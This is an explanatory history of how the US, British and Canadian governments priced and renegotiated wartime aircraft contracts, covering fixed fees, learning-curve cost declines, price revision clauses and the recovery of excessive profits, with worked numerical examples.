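The table compares the bomber contract with the two main alternatives. It assumes that the auditors accept all $130 million of the cost, that the percentage contract pays 5 percent, and that the fixed price is $105 million.

| Contract | Government pays | Company's profit | Who bears the $30 million overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost plus 5 percent of cost | $136.5 million | $6.5 million | Government, which also pays $1.5 million more profit |
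| Cost plus a fixed fee of $5 million | $135 million | $5 million | Government |
| Fixed price of $105 million | $105 million | loss of $25 million | Company |

The fixed fee saves the government only $1.5 million compared with the percentage contract, and the company's profit falls from 5 percent of cost to about 3.8 percent. Any larger advantage would come from removing the reward for overspending.

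The fixed price looks far cheaper for the government only because the estimate was too low and the company could absorb the loss. A small aircraft company might fail before delivering the bombers, or the government might have to rescue it. If the estimate had been too high and the work had cost $80 million, the government would have paid $105 million under the fixed price and $85 million under the fixed fee.

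### Buying aircraft before anyone knew their cost

The government ordered the Boeing B-29, a much larger bomber than its predecessors, in large numbers before anyone had built one on a production line. In June 1941 it ordered 14 service-test aircraft at about $1.4 million each, according to Nuclear Companion, a website on the history of nuclear weapons. When the first prototype flew in September 1942, the government had already set aside $1.5 billion for airframes and ordered 1,665 of them. A firm price for the whole order would have been a guess, and Boeing would have had good reason to guess high.

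The War Department also used cost repayment for narrower purposes than buying whole aircraft. Some fixed-price contracts repaid the actual cost of tooling, training workers or rearranging a plant, while the company took the risk on the rest. Other contracts repaid the cost of sending mechanics to service products the government had bought separately. Companies could also begin work under a letter of intent, a preliminary agreement that might authorize repayment before the two sides had written a full contract.

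In these mixed contracts the government took on the costs that were hardest to predict. A company might know fairly well how many hours a wing would take once the production line was running, but not how often the Army would make it move the machines.

### Whether a fixed fee discouraged saving

Under a fixed fee, a company gets no share of what it saves and pays nothing for waste that the auditors miss. Hensel and McClung thought producers should earn different rates of profit according to their skill in reducing costs. A fee agreed before the work starts cannot reward that skill unless the contract adds a bonus for savings.

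Auditors could only partly make up for this. They could reject an entertainment bill or wages charged for an absent worker, but an expensive way of building a wing could still produce accurate payrolls and genuine invoices. Confirming that every cost was real and allowable did not show whether a better-run factory would have spent less.

A company still had other reasons to be efficient. If it finished the bombers in 12 months instead of 18, it earned the same $5 million sooner and could start on another order. It also had to think about its reputation with its main customer and its costs after the war. These reasons were weaker than the incentive of keeping the savings, particularly when the government needed every factory it could get.

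The manufacturers had some evidence that costs fell sharply. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America's *Renegotiation of the Aircraft Industry*, a brief the manufacturers wrote in about mid-1944, reports that West Coast companies needed 1.67 hours of direct labor for each pound of airframe in January 1943 and only 0.87 in December. That drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies on fixed fees stopped improving. But the figures cannot show whether fixed-price contracts would have reduced costs faster, because they combine different kinds of companies and contracts, and workers become faster with practice under any kind of contract.

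Evidence from much later points toward sharing the savings. Department of Defense guidance on choosing contract types cites the department's own 2014 analysis, which found that contracts that adjust profit to cost were strongly associated with better cost and schedule results. This is also only a correlation. Officials tend to choose such contracts when they can set a believable target, and work with a believable target is easier to finish on budget.

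The criticism is strongest for repeat orders, where both sides know roughly what an aircraft should cost and the government gives up a useful incentive for little in return. It is much weaker for a new bomber, because a company that faces a fixed price can add a large allowance for the unknown, and the government may pay for risks that never materialize. *The Jetmakers*, a history of the postwar aircraft industry, judges that the fixed fee worked well compared with the percentage contracts of the First World War. That is a low standard, but it is the one Congress had in mind.

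### The companies' complaint about refused costs

A fixed fee was supposed to remove the risk of loss, but the manufacturers said it did not. They had to make quick decisions without knowing which costs the Army's or Navy's auditors would later accept, and they often chose whatever would produce the most planes. If a company flew in parts to keep an assembly line moving, for example, it might learn months later that the government would not reimburse the freight charges.

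The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America also worried about GAO, which it expected to refuse indirect charges such as advertising and legal expenses, as well as the cost of surplus materials. These items could add up to large sums even if each might be small.

The arithmetic partly supports them. In the bomber contract, the company incurs $130 million in costs and earns a $5 million fee. If auditors disallow 3.8 percent of those costs, its losses cancel out the fee. The overrun increases this risk because it adds $30 million in costs that auditors can question without raising the fee.

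Most aircraft companies also had little money to fall back on. At the end of 1942, the average company in a Harvard study of eleven large manufacturers had $1.09 in cash, inventory and other current assets for every dollar due within a year. The average for comparable companies outside aviation was $2.20. Even a modest refusal could therefore leave an aircraft company short of cash while it still reported a profit.

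Still, the manufacturers had reason to stress the danger, because they were asking the renegotiation boards to let them keep more profit. They wrote that refusals "may amount to a sizeable percentage" of fixed-fee business but, in making that case, gave no total for what auditors had refused. The complaint about advertising is also weak, because the services had warned companies in April 1942 that they would not normally pay for advertising.

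Surplus materials are a better example. The Army often changed a design after the company had bought parts for the old one. If auditors then refused to pay for the leftover parts, the company bore the cost of the government's decision. A rule that let companies ask for a binding answer before they spent the money would have addressed much of this complaint, though it would have caused some delay.

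### Why the services returned to fixed prices

The main argument for the fixed fee weakened as factories gained experience. Once a company had built several hundred aircraft of one type, both sides could base a price on its records. A fixed price would let the company profit from further savings and spare the government the work of checking each month's claims.

That work was considerable even after the War Department told its auditors to stop duplicating the company's own checks. The 1946 manual had separate instructions on everything from cafeteria losses to plant newspapers. Hughes had complained of the same burden in 1918.

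*The Jetmakers* reports that after the war the services planned to start a program with a cost-plus-a-fixed-fee contract, while the cost was too uncertain to estimate within 30 percent either way, and then negotiate fixed prices for later batches. If an aircraft order is estimated at $100 million, an error of up to 30 percent means it could cost anywhere from $70 million to $130 million. At a fixed price of $105 million, the company could make $35 million or lose $25 million, and either result would depend more on the error in the estimate than on how well the company had managed the work.

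The government and the company could change the contract while costs were still falling, as long as they could predict those costs well enough to bargain. But the company usually knew more about its costs than the government did, and once it could keep the savings, it had a stronger reason to argue for a high price.

### Fee limits in 2026

Congress still bans percentage-of-cost contracts and still limits fixed fees by the estimate, but the ceilings are higher than in 1940. For the armed forces, the U.S. Code's *Cost contracts* section sets them at:

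- 15 percent of estimated cost for experimental, developmental or research work;
- 10 percent for most other work;
- 6 percent of a public works or utility project's estimated cost for architects and engineers, a limit that covers their costs as well as their fee.

The U.S. Code's *Title 41, §3905* sets the same three percentage limits on fees for civilian agencies. A company must notify the agency before giving a subcontractor a fixed-fee contract, and the agency may audit the books of both the company and the subcontractor.

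If the Army ordered the 400 bombers today as ordinary production, the fee could reach $10 million. The fee on a $100 million contract to develop a new bomber could reach $15 million, more than twice the 1940 maximum.

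## Setting fixed prices while production costs were falling

Fixed prices relied on cost estimates, which quickly went out of date in aircraft production. A company's records showed what it had spent on the aircraft it had already built, but the next ones usually took less labor. A price that matched past costs could therefore bring a very large profit, even when both sides had bargained honestly. The United States, Britain and Canada each looked for ways to lower prices as costs fell.

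### The learning curve

Theodore P. Wright, an engineer at the Curtiss aircraft company, gave a formula for the fall in production costs in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*, which the Journal of the Aeronautical Sciences published in 1936. He found that labor per aircraft fell by about 20 percent each time the number built doubled. Material costs also fell, but more slowly.

The formula is:

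hours for the nth aircraft = a × n^b

In this formula, a is the hours the first aircraft takes, and b determines how fast the hours fall. For a 20 percent fall with each doubling, 2^b has to equal 0.8, so b is about −0.32. Wright applied his formula to the average labor for all the aircraft built so far, but many later analysts have applied it to the nth aircraft alone, as here.

If the first aircraft of a new type takes 100,000 hours, the later ones take:

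| Aircraft | Hours of labor |
|---|---|
| 1st | 100,000 |
| 2nd | 80,000 |
| 4th | 64,000 |
| 100th | 22,700 |
| 1,100th | 10,500 |

The hours fall because workers get used to their tasks, engineers correct the drawings and design better tools, and managers learn to get parts to the line in the right order. The formula describes only the combined result. A major design change can push the hours back up.

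### A fair price for the first hundred aircraft

Suppose the company and the Army agree on $110,000 for each of the first 100 aircraft, and the Army then orders 1,000 more at the same price. Labor and overhead together cost $2 an hour, and materials and parts cost $40,000 per aircraft throughout.

| Average per aircraft | First 100 | Next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labor | 32,650 | 13,670 |
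| Labor and overhead | $65,300 | $27,300 |
| Materials and parts | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total cost | $105,300 | $67,300 |
| Price | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Profit | $4,700 | $42,700 |
| Profit on cost | 4.5 percent | 63 percent |

The company earns $470,000 on the first hundred aircraft and $42.7 million on the next thousand. The price was fair for the aircraft it was meant to cover, so neither side has misled the other. In a real factory, overhead might fall more slowly than labor, which would shrink the windfall.

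Basing the price on the company's latest costs would only partly solve the problem, because costs would keep falling. The 100th aircraft costs about $85,400. If the Army paid that amount for each of the next thousand, with nothing added for profit, the company would still make a profit of 27 percent on cost.

The two sides could instead use the curve to forecast future costs, but a small error in the forecast can turn an expected profit into a loss. Suppose they know what the 100th aircraft cost and expect labor to keep falling by 20 percent each time total output doubles. They set a price of $70,700, which is 5 percent above the expected average cost. If labor falls by only 15 percent with each doubling, the average cost is about $71,200, and the company loses an average of about $500 per aircraft.

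### Labor and prices during the war

Labor per pound of airframe on the West Coast fell 48 percent during 1943, from 1.67 to 0.87 hours. The drop since 1940 was much larger, according to the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America. Where companies had needed 100 workers to build an attack bomber in 1940, they needed 9 by the middle of 1943. They needed 10 for a medium bomber and 5 for a fast interceptor.

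The Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment* gives the production figures needed to compare the West Coast figure with the learning curve. Boeing's Seattle plant built 1,456 B-17 bombers between January 1940 and the end of 1942, and its total reached 3,796 by the end of 1943. If labor per bomber fell by 20 percent with each doubling of total output, each bomber would have taken about 27 percent less labor at the end of 1943 than a year earlier. Douglas had only just started building B-17s at Long Beach, where the total rose from 85 to 1,037 during 1943. The same formula gives a fall of about 55 percent there.

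A regional fall of 48 percent is therefore plausible for a mix of old and new production lines. It does not prove that the formula held, because hours per pound can also fall when factories switch to larger aircraft or send work to subcontractors whose hours they do not count.

The chamber also gave prices for the B-17, two fighters (the P-38 and P-47) and the C-54, a four-engined transport. It was arguing for higher profits, so it had an interest in showing large price reductions. Warbirds and Airshows' *Cost of US WWII Aircraft* reproduces official estimates from the budget office of the Army's Air Technical Service Command, averaged over the programs approved in each fiscal year. The table compares the two sets of figures, with the official ones rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

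| Aircraft | Chamber's price | Fall | Official cost | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17, 1942 to 1944 | $240,000 to $125,000 | 48% | $259,000 to $204,000 | 21% |
| P-38, 1941 to 1944 | $87,000 to $67,000 | 23% | $134,000 to $97,000 | 28% |
| P-47, 1942 to 1944 | just over $70,000 to $57,000 | about 20% | $106,000 to $86,000 | 19% |
| C-54, 1942 to 1944 | $390,000 to $208,000 | 47% | $370,000 to $285,000 | 23% |

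The official figures also show that all four aircraft became cheaper. The reductions for the fighters roughly match those the chamber reported, but the reductions for the B-17 and the C-54 are only about half as large.

In 1944 the official cost was nearly $80,000 higher than the chamber's price for each of the four-engined aircraft, and about $30,000 higher for each of the fighters. The likely reason is that the chamber gave only the price paid to the airframe builder, while the Army also counted engines and other equipment it bought separately. If so, the chamber's figures show how much cheaper its members' work became, but overstate the saving on a complete aircraft. This explanation does not fit the chamber's 1942 price for the C-54, which is higher than the Army's estimate for the whole aircraft.

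### American price revision clauses

In March 1942 the War Department authorized two contract clauses that let the price change once some of the real costs were known. Officials from the War Department, the Navy and the War Production Board had drafted them as an alternative to the fixed fee. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, told a Senate subcommittee that costs would be high while a company was learning the work and that "a time will come when costs will suddenly drop", but that nobody could predict when or by how much.

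Two War Department lawyers, Marbury and Bowie, in *Renegotiation and Procurement*, describe how the clauses worked:

1. **First price:** The company stated the cost estimate on which the price rested.
2. **Trigger:** It completed an agreed part of the order, early in the contract.
3. **Cost statement:** It reported what that part had cost.
4. **New price:** The two sides used the report to reset the price.

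Under one clause, the price could only go down. The company reported the cost of a preliminary run as production got under way, then the cost of a test run once the work had become more typical. The test run's cost served as the forecast for the rest of the order. If the cost of the preliminary run plus this forecast came to less than the original estimate, the price fell automatically.

The other clause let the two sides raise or lower the price by agreement, and the new price could apply back to the first aircraft. The services originally called this a renegotiation clause, so it was easy to confuse with the renegotiation law that Congress passed a month later.

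How much the Army paid depended heavily on when the price was revised and whether the revision covered aircraft already built. The next table uses the same order for 1,100 aircraft at $110,000 each. At each revision, the Army sets the price of later aircraft at the average cost of the last ten built plus $4,700. If the revision also covers the earlier aircraft, the Army pays their actual cost plus $4,700 each.

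| Price revision | Company's total profit |
|---|---|
| None | $43.1 million |
| After 100 aircraft, for later aircraft only | $23.9 million |
| After 600 aircraft, for later aircraft only | $23.3 million |
| After 600 aircraft, for the whole order | $6.5 million |

An early revision leaves the company a large profit because costs keep falling afterward. A late revision uses better information, but if it applies only to later aircraft, the company keeps the profit it has already earned, which is most of the total. Applying the late revision retroactively recovers most of that profit but removes the company's reason to save money on the first 600 aircraft. The table assumes that costs fall equally fast in every case, but a company with less to gain might cut costs more slowly.

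Both clauses also gave the company a reason to inflate its costs during the test run. If it wasted $1,000 on each of ten test aircraft, it would spend $10,000 but raise the total price of the next thousand aircraft by $1 million. The downward-only clause had the same effect as long as costs stayed below the original estimate. It also encouraged a high initial price, because the company had to bear any overrun. The clause that allowed increases removed much of that risk, so the company had less need to include a safety margin in the initial price.

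Once the Army had set the new price, the company could keep whatever it saved on the remaining aircraft. Marbury and Bowie therefore considered an early revision essential. They thought the clauses combined the main advantages of fixed-price and fixed-fee contracts, though they claimed an incentive to cut costs only for the period after the revision ("at least during performance after the price was adjusted").

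Some companies lowered their prices without any such clause. The War Department expected one voluntary reduction to save $40 million.

### How Britain investigated aircraft costs

Britain had faced the same problem since it began to rearm in the mid-1930s. *Contracts and Finance* (Ashworth, 1953), the official history of British war contracts, describes how the Air Ministry tried to negotiate fixed prices with the aircraft companies. At first, few companies would commit to a price, even for aircraft they already knew how to build. By February 1938 the ministry had ordered 10,219 airframes, and the companies had not yet quoted a price for 4,943 of them.

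From 1936, the ministry and the industry's trade association handled this problem by applying the McLintock Agreement, named after the accountant who negotiated for the companies. If the ministry and a company could not agree on a price, the ministry paid the actual cost of two preliminary batches plus a profit, then tried again to fix a price for the rest. Most companies accepted a fixed price at that stage. In the financial year 1938–39, about two-thirds of aircraft price settlements were at fixed prices.

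The ministry did not rely only on what a company had spent. Its technical cost officers worked out what the job ought to cost:

- They studied the detailed drawings and inspected the company's machines.
- They listed the operations needed and estimated how long each should take.
- They converted the time into wages and added the cost of materials.
- They compared their estimate with that of the company's own production experts.

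Differences between the two estimates often came from inefficient methods, which the company then had to replan. Accountants estimated the overhead separately, and the contracts staff added a profit and began bargaining. This process made it harder for a company to gain from a wasteful test run, because the officers could question the time taken as well as the money spent.

Wages were a weak point in the estimates. Until mid-1942 the officers used workers' actual average hourly earnings, including piecework bonuses. Many companies paid extravagant bonuses that bore little relation to efficiency, and the estimates passed the cost on to the government. In June 1942 the Ministry of Aircraft Production, which had taken over aircraft buying from the Air Ministry, stopped allowing bonuses above 50 percent of the basic wage in its estimates. In March 1943 it cut the allowance to 27.5 percent, the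 minimum bonus that workers were then guaranteed. Ashworth could not tell whether these limits reduced costs, because too many other things were changing at once.

The main drawback of technical costing was that it took time. The Air Ministry increased its staff for this work from 10 in 1934 to 74 by February 1938, but there continued to be more wartime orders than the staff could handle. From December 1940 the Ministry of Aircraft Production therefore used a clause that let production start at a provisional price. The two sides later agreed on a "fair and reasonable" price, and whichever side had gained from the difference repaid it. If they could not agree, the minister decided. Officials could inspect the company's works and books, and those of any subcontractor with orders worth £1,000 or more.

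On average, the ministry and the company agreed on the price about a quarter of the way through production, so the company could still save money on most of the order. But in the financial year 1943–44, the ministry settled prices for 3,823 of about 24,000 aircraft only after delivery, too late for a fixed price to encourage savings.

The Ministry of Supply, which bought tanks and guns, had a worse problem because it relied more heavily on checking costs after the work was done. By the end of May 1942 it had not yet checked the costs of 12,800 finished contracts. Cost reports often came too late to help set the next price, so the ministry placed still more contracts that needed checking.

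### Britain's return on capital

The British government also had to decide how much profit to include in the price. The aircraft industry's turnover grew from £5–6 million in 1934 to £42 million in 1938, but its own capital did not grow in proportion. The same margin on cost therefore brought a much higher return on capital.

A second McLintock Agreement, signed in July 1939, lowered the profit rate as a company's turnover grew, from 6 percent on its earlier level of business to 3 percent on the newest. But when the Ministry of Aircraft Production made rough estimates for six companies, it still found excessive returns on capital, ranging from 9.5 to 28.1 percent. In March 1941 it gave notice that it would end the agreement, and from then on it negotiated with each company separately.

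The Ministry of Aircraft Production now based profit on the capital a company employed. From September 1941 the basic rate for government contracts generally was 7.5 percent, but the ministry expected to allow 10 to 15 percent to a fully efficient company that accepted the risk of a fixed price. Officials converted this return into a percentage of cost by comparing the company's capital with its yearly volume of work. Government-owned factories and machines counted as capital at only one-eighth of their value.

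Suppose a company employs £1 million of its own capital and £800,000 of government plant, and its work costs £5 million a year. Officials count its capital as £1.1 million. At 15 percent of that capital, the allowed profit is £165,000, or 3.3 percent of cost. If the company doubles its output without adding capital, its allowed margin falls to 1.65 percent, and its expected profit stays at £165,000.

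In practice, a group of aircraft companies earned much more than the prices were supposed to give them:

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit on cost | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Actual profit on cost | 6.4% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Expected profit on capital | 12.8% | 14.4% | 12.6% | 14.9% |
| Actual profit on capital | 18.5% | 21.6% | 19–20% | 29.7% |

The ministry knew the companies' latest costs when it set these prices, but costs kept falling. In the first three years, the companies' profit on cost was about 2 percentage points higher than expected. In 1944 the yearly cost of their work was about five times their capital, so each extra point of profit on cost added about five points to the return on capital.

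The ministry could not simply deduct the expected saving from the price in advance. At least one important company did work each year worth more than ten times its capital. Even a 15 percent return on capital would have given it a profit of less than 1.5 percent on cost, so deducting the usual saving would have meant offering it a contract at a loss.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee thought the aircraft profits too high. Ashworth considered it illogical to demand fixed prices as an incentive for companies to cut costs, and then complain when the cuts raised profits. That is a fair answer if the fixed prices caused the savings, but he acknowledged that nobody could prove they did. British tanks also became considerably cheaper during the war, although the government bought nearly all of them under contracts that repaid actual costs up to a maximum.

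Tax also weakened the incentive to cut costs. From 1940 Britain taxed profits above a company's standard profit at 100 percent and promised to repay a fifth of the tax after the war. A company already earning more than its standard therefore gained little from further savings, at least in the short term.

Businessmen were used to thinking of profit as a share of sales, and they objected to measuring it against capital. They argued that a fixed return on capital gave a higher margin to a company that produced less. The ministries partly met this objection by allowing more profit for efficiency. The businessmen also complained that officials valued assets at their original cost less depreciation, so a company that had paid high prices for its buildings could earn more than one that had expanded prudently. Ashworth agreed that this was an anomaly. The government replied that nobody had suggested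 a better method for industry as a whole.

The ministry tried to agree a general profit formula with companies. It offered a basic 8 percent on a company's own capital, with additions for fast turnover, risk and efficiency that could bring the total to 19.5 percent in rare cases. It gave up in July 1943, partly because it was already getting better prices from individual companies and partly because it expected political trouble if a minister signed a document allowing a return that high.

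### Canada's short contracts

Canada kept its contracts short, so a mistaken price could not last long. Withrow reported that few Canadian contracts ran for more than six months. Government accountants constantly audited the large contracts, and the Department of Munitions and Supply used the results to set the next price.

When the department first ordered large quantities of a small item, it compared each manufacturer's estimate with British costs and usually cut the estimate a little. It then signed a target contract with a profit of 5 percent. The manufacturer kept a quarter of any saving below the estimate and lost a quarter of any overrun from its profit, but always kept at least 3 percent.

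Suppose the estimate is $100 per item. If the actual cost is $92, the manufacturer receives that cost, its $5 profit and $2 of the saving, or $99 in all. If the cost is $104, its profit falls to $4. Once the overrun reaches about 8 percent, the profit is at its minimum, and the manufacturer has no further reason under that contract to control its costs.

The first contract also served as a trial run. The second usually had a fixed price based on the costs revealed by the first, plus 5 percent. The price of the third started from the costs at the end of the second, and so on. The department also bought the extra equipment that factories needed to convert to war work, so that manufacturers would not bid up the price.

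In the most striking case, the first contract for a part of a shell set a cost of $6.50 and a profit of about 30 cents. Later contracts brought the price down to 67 cents, yet the manufacturer earned more in total than before. At a 5 percent margin, that would have required selling more than nine times as many parts. Practice alone is unlikely to explain such a fall. If costs dropped 20 percent with each doubling of the number built, that number would have had to grow more than a thousandfold. Withrow credited larger volume, new machinery and processes, and cheaper materials.

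Frequent repricing passed savings on to the government quickly, but it also reduced the reward for making them. If a manufacturer found a cheaper method in the fifth month of a six-month contract, it might keep the savings for only a month before the next contract lowered the price. It could gain by waiting to use the method until the new contract had begun. To discourage this, the department took a refusal to lower prices into account when it awarded the next contract, and under some contracts it tried to give manufacturers part of their earlier savings in the next one.

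Short fixed-price contracts were only part of the Canadian system. For small numbers of large items, the department mainly used maximum-price contracts, under which it paid the audited cost plus 5 percent, up to the maximum. A company therefore gained nothing immediately by cutting costs, but officials found that nearly all companies repeatedly cut them anyway. Between 50 and 60 percent of Canada's war production came from government-owned plants, whose managers received a fee of up to 3 percent of estimated cost and, in most contracts, a share of any savings.

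Canada had some advantages that the United States lacked. It had so few manufacturers that officials could deal with each one personally. The government had also frozen prices in December 1941, which made future costs easier to predict.

Withrow concluded that Canada had prevented nearly all excessive profits without needing a law to recover them afterward. But he relied on information from the department's own officials and gave no overall figures for what companies had earned. Canada had also begun to recover excess profits afterward through a new, optional type of contract. Auditors examined all the war work a company had done over six months or a year, and the company returned any profit above an agreed percentage of cost.

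## How renegotiation recovered excessive profits

In April 1942 the United States began requiring nearly every company with substantial war business to undergo a review like the one in Canada's optional contracts. Officials usually examined a year's war profits at a time and recovered the part they judged excessive, as a refund or through lower prices on later deliveries.

### From a 6 percent limit to section 403

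By early 1942 some fixed-price contracts were producing very large profits. Most of the companies were willing to lower their prices when the War Department asked, according to Marbury and Bowie. But reports of the profits had already put pressure on Congress to act.

On March 28, Representative Francis Case of South Dakota proposed an amendment to a military spending bill. It would have required the Army and Navy to withhold the final payment on each contract until the company had certified its costs and made a satisfactory agreement for "renegotiation and reimbursement". Case took the idea from the War Department's new price revision clause, and the Supreme Court's Bethlehem decision six weeks earlier had also influenced him. When another member objected that a spending bill could not order administrative action of this kind, Case offered a second version that replaced the officials' judgment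 with a fixed limit, requiring a company to agree to return all profit above 6 percent. He did not specify whether he meant 6 percent of price, cost or capital. The House adopted the amendment without debate, by 70 votes to 8.

The War and Navy Departments protested to the Senate that officials should judge each company separately. In March 1943 they explained why in a joint statement with the Treasury Department and the Maritime Commission. The agencies argued that a flat rate treated a product's inventor and its imitator alike, and that the same sales could require very different amounts of capital, skill and work. They did not think taxes could recover excessive profits either, because such profits appeared erratically, at some companies and not at others, while a tax had to apply equally to all businesses.

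At the request of a Senate subcommittee, the departments drafted a substitute. Congress kept its basic idea but gave the government much more power:

| | Departments' draft | Law of April 28, 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Profits affected | Mainly money the government had not yet paid | Also profits the company had already received |
| Contracts with a renegotiation clause | Those the Secretary chose | All above $100,000 |
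| If the two sides disagreed | No power to compel the company | The Secretary could set the price |
| Time limit | While the contract was running | Up to three years after the war |

The new law was section 403 of the Sixth Supplemental National Defense Appropriation Act. Three days before it took effect, the War Department had created a price adjustment board to negotiate voluntary reductions. The board then took charge of compulsory ones.

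### Why officials reviewed a whole year at once

Section 403 referred to the price of each contract, but officials could not examine every war contract and subcontract within a reasonable time. Until they did, companies faced a liability of unknown size, which made them reluctant to sign new contracts. The departments therefore began reviewing all of a company's war business for a fiscal year together. The company could then offset losses on some contracts against profits on others, and neither side had to divide every shared cost among individual contracts.

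William Marbury, a War Department lawyer, told the Senate Finance Committee in September 1942 that a company that had reached a settlement for a given year could consider that year closed. Senator Robert Taft doubted that the law allowed such a promise. In October Congress amended the law to authorize both yearly reviews and final agreements, and to exempt companies with no more than $100,000 in war sales a year.

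The yearly review had a serious drawback because officials found it easiest to wait for the company's annual accounts, and by then the company had already spent the money. Marbury and Bowie acknowledged that renegotiation had become in effect a 100 percent tax on whatever profits officials considered excessive. Like a flat profit limit, it gave companies little reason to keep costs down. Contracting officers who expected a later review also had less reason to bargain hard at the start.

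In January 1943 the War Department introduced contract clauses that reset the price every three to six months. If the contracting officer was satisfied with the company's cost figures and the new price, he could exempt that price from renegotiation. The company then kept any savings it made before the next price was set. But the clauses suited only large contracts and companies with good cost accounts.

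### What the law covered

The $100,000 contract threshold determined only which contracts had to contain a renegotiation clause. A company with twenty $10,000 contracts in a year had $200,000 of war sales, so officials could review its profits even though none of its contracts mentioned renegotiation. Officials added together the sales of companies under common control.

Older contracts were open to review unless the government had made the final payment before April 28, 1942. If it had not, officials could review even profits from 1941 or earlier.

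The law also covered subcontractors at every level, which the departments took to include makers of aircraft parts, the suppliers of their materials, and companies that sold them machines. If 60 percent of a machine maker's sales went into war production, officials could review the profit on that 60 percent. Selling an ordinary commercial product, or selling at a price the government had already capped, did not exempt a company.

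The main exemption was for raw materials in their first usable form, such as aluminum ingots. A company that made its own ingots and rolled them into aircraft sheet could count the ingots at their market price. If the ingots cost 10 cents a pound to make and had a market price of 15 cents, the company kept the 5-cent difference, and officials reviewed only its profit on the sheet.

Contracts with foreign governments and with states were also exempt. The departments could exempt work done abroad, contracts of 30 days or less, and others whose profit was predictable from the start. The law at first mostly did not cover government corporations such as the Defense Plant Corporation, but in July 1943 Congress extended it to four of them, retroactive to April 1942.

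Officials left civilian business out of the review and considered fixed fees separately from fixed-price work. They allowed more costs than the auditors of fixed-fee contracts did, because Congress had told them to recognize the kinds of expenses that companies could deduct for tax. These included interest on money borrowed for war work and a reasonable amount of advertising to keep a company's name before the public. Officials did not allow money set aside to convert a factory back to peacetime production, since nobody knew when the war would end or what the conversion would cost.

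### How the Army Air Forces handled a case

A company dealt with only one agency, whose decision covered the company's work for all the departments. *Administrative Machinery and Procedures for Renegotiation*, which Boyd wrote in late 1943 while serving on the War Department's board, describes how a case began. An assignment office looked for likely companies in summaries of tax returns and reports from contracting officers. It asked each company for basic figures, and two analysts reviewed the reply independently. If excessive profits seemed possible, the office assigned the case to the agency most concerned with that kind of product, so that the same people could compare similar companies.

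Cases for the Army Air Forces went to a price adjustment office at Wright Field in Dayton, Ohio, which passed most of them to a district office in New York, Detroit, Chicago, Wichita or Los Angeles. A panel of two or three negotiators at the district office then took over. A negotiator could not handle the case of a company in which he had an interest.

For a review of its 1942 profits, a company supplied its accounts for 1941, 1942 and 1943 to date. It described its prewar business, separated war sales from civilian sales, and listed everyone it had paid more than $10,000 a year. It also reported any loans or factories the government had provided. A cost analyst checked the figures but normally relied on the company's outside accountants instead of auditing its books. This was far less work than auditing a fixed-fee contract, but it also meant officials usually accepted the company's own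 division of costs between war and civilian work.

The Air Forces tried to visit every plant and hold at least one meeting there. After hearing the company's case, the negotiator took a proposal to the district's price adjustment board, which had to approve it before he could make an offer. If the company accepted, he and the cost analyst wrote a report justifying the amount. The agreement then went through Wright Field and the Air Forces' Washington office to the War Department board. District supervisors were about to receive power to approve settlements themselves for companies with sales of up to $5 million. After final approval, officials could reopen a settlement only for fraud or if estimated figures proved materially wrong.

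A company that rejected the offer could appear before the district board. If it still refused, the case moved up the same chain to Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, who could set the amount himself. He could deduct it from what the government owed the company or order the company's customers to withhold it. The company could then sue.

Refunds went to the Treasury, so the Air Forces could not spend them on more aircraft. A company could pay in installments, normally finishing by the end of the following fiscal year. If its current prices were still too high, the negotiators also had to arrange reductions on future deliveries. They could lower the price of each aircraft, take a flat percentage off all war sales, or require a minimum total saving. Whichever method they used, the company could still face another review the next year.

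On September 13, 1943, the War Department board employed 175 people, 109 of them stenographers and clerks. The Army's price adjustment sections employed another 1,644, including 390 in the Air Forces, 131 of them clerical. Most of the specialists came from private business. Time reported that 9,743 companies faced renegotiation in the spring of 1943, after the War Department had reviewed 1,658 in its first year.

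### How the boards judged a profit

In their joint statement, the departments told the boards to compare each company with others on:

- its prices and any reductions it had made;
- its efficiency in cutting costs and using materials, factories and workers;
- the quality of its products, how hard they were to make, and how quickly it delivered them;
- the kind and amount of work it gave to subcontractors;
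- its inventions and development work;
- the technical help it gave other producers, and how that help might hurt its own business after the war.

They also considered risks such as rising wages, spoiled work, canceled orders and guarantees of performance. The departments gave no weights for these factors.

The government stated some general rules for renegotiation. The profit margin should fall as volume grew, particularly when a company's sales were very large for its own capital and plant and the government had supplied the rest, as in much of the aircraft industry. Prewar profits were a useful comparison, especially if the company still made similar products, but a company was not entitled to its peacetime margin in wartime. Nor could it keep excessive profits just because it needed cash to finance its larger volume.

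The boards also had to consider why a profit was high. A company that set its price close to its expected costs risked a loss, so it deserved more profit than one that had overcharged. The departments wanted to move an overcharging company's allowed profit toward the fee it might have received under a fixed-fee contract, since its risk had been little greater than under such a contract.

The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America used several of these factors when it asked for better treatment of the industry's 1943 profits. Aircraft companies had designed the planes they were building, whereas most makers of tanks, guns and ships worked from government designs. Aircraft companies had also taught automobile companies how to build aircraft, and the chamber complained that the boards then let the automobile companies keep more profit on the work. If accurate, this complaint was strong,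 because the boards were supposed to reward both design and technical help. The chamber also argued that aircraft companies were short of working capital, but this argument was weaker because the departments had specifically rejected such a shortage as a reason to keep excessive profits.

### One aircraft company's review

Suppose an aircraft company delivers 500 fighters in 1942 at $200,000 each, for total sales of $100 million. It reports costs of $82 million and a profit of $18 million. But the costs include $2 million it has set aside to convert the factory after the war. The panel disallows that item, which raises the profit to $20 million before tax.

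The company also has a contract with a fixed fee of $2.5 million, which the panel considers separately and leaves unchanged. The panel ignores $3 million of civilian sales.

Before the war, the company sold $5 million of aircraft a year and made $600,000, or 12 percent of sales. Its war sales are twenty times larger, but it has only $8 million of its own capital and does much of the work in a government factory. These facts point to a lower margin. On the other hand, it designed the fighter, has cut its costs faster than similar companies, and has trained an automobile company to build the same plane. The two sides negotiate as follows:

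| | Panel's offer | Company's proposal | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $12 million | $8 million | $11 million |
| Profit kept | $8 million | $12 million | $9 million |
| Profit on the reduced price | 9.1% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Profit on the company's own capital | 100% | 150% | 113% |

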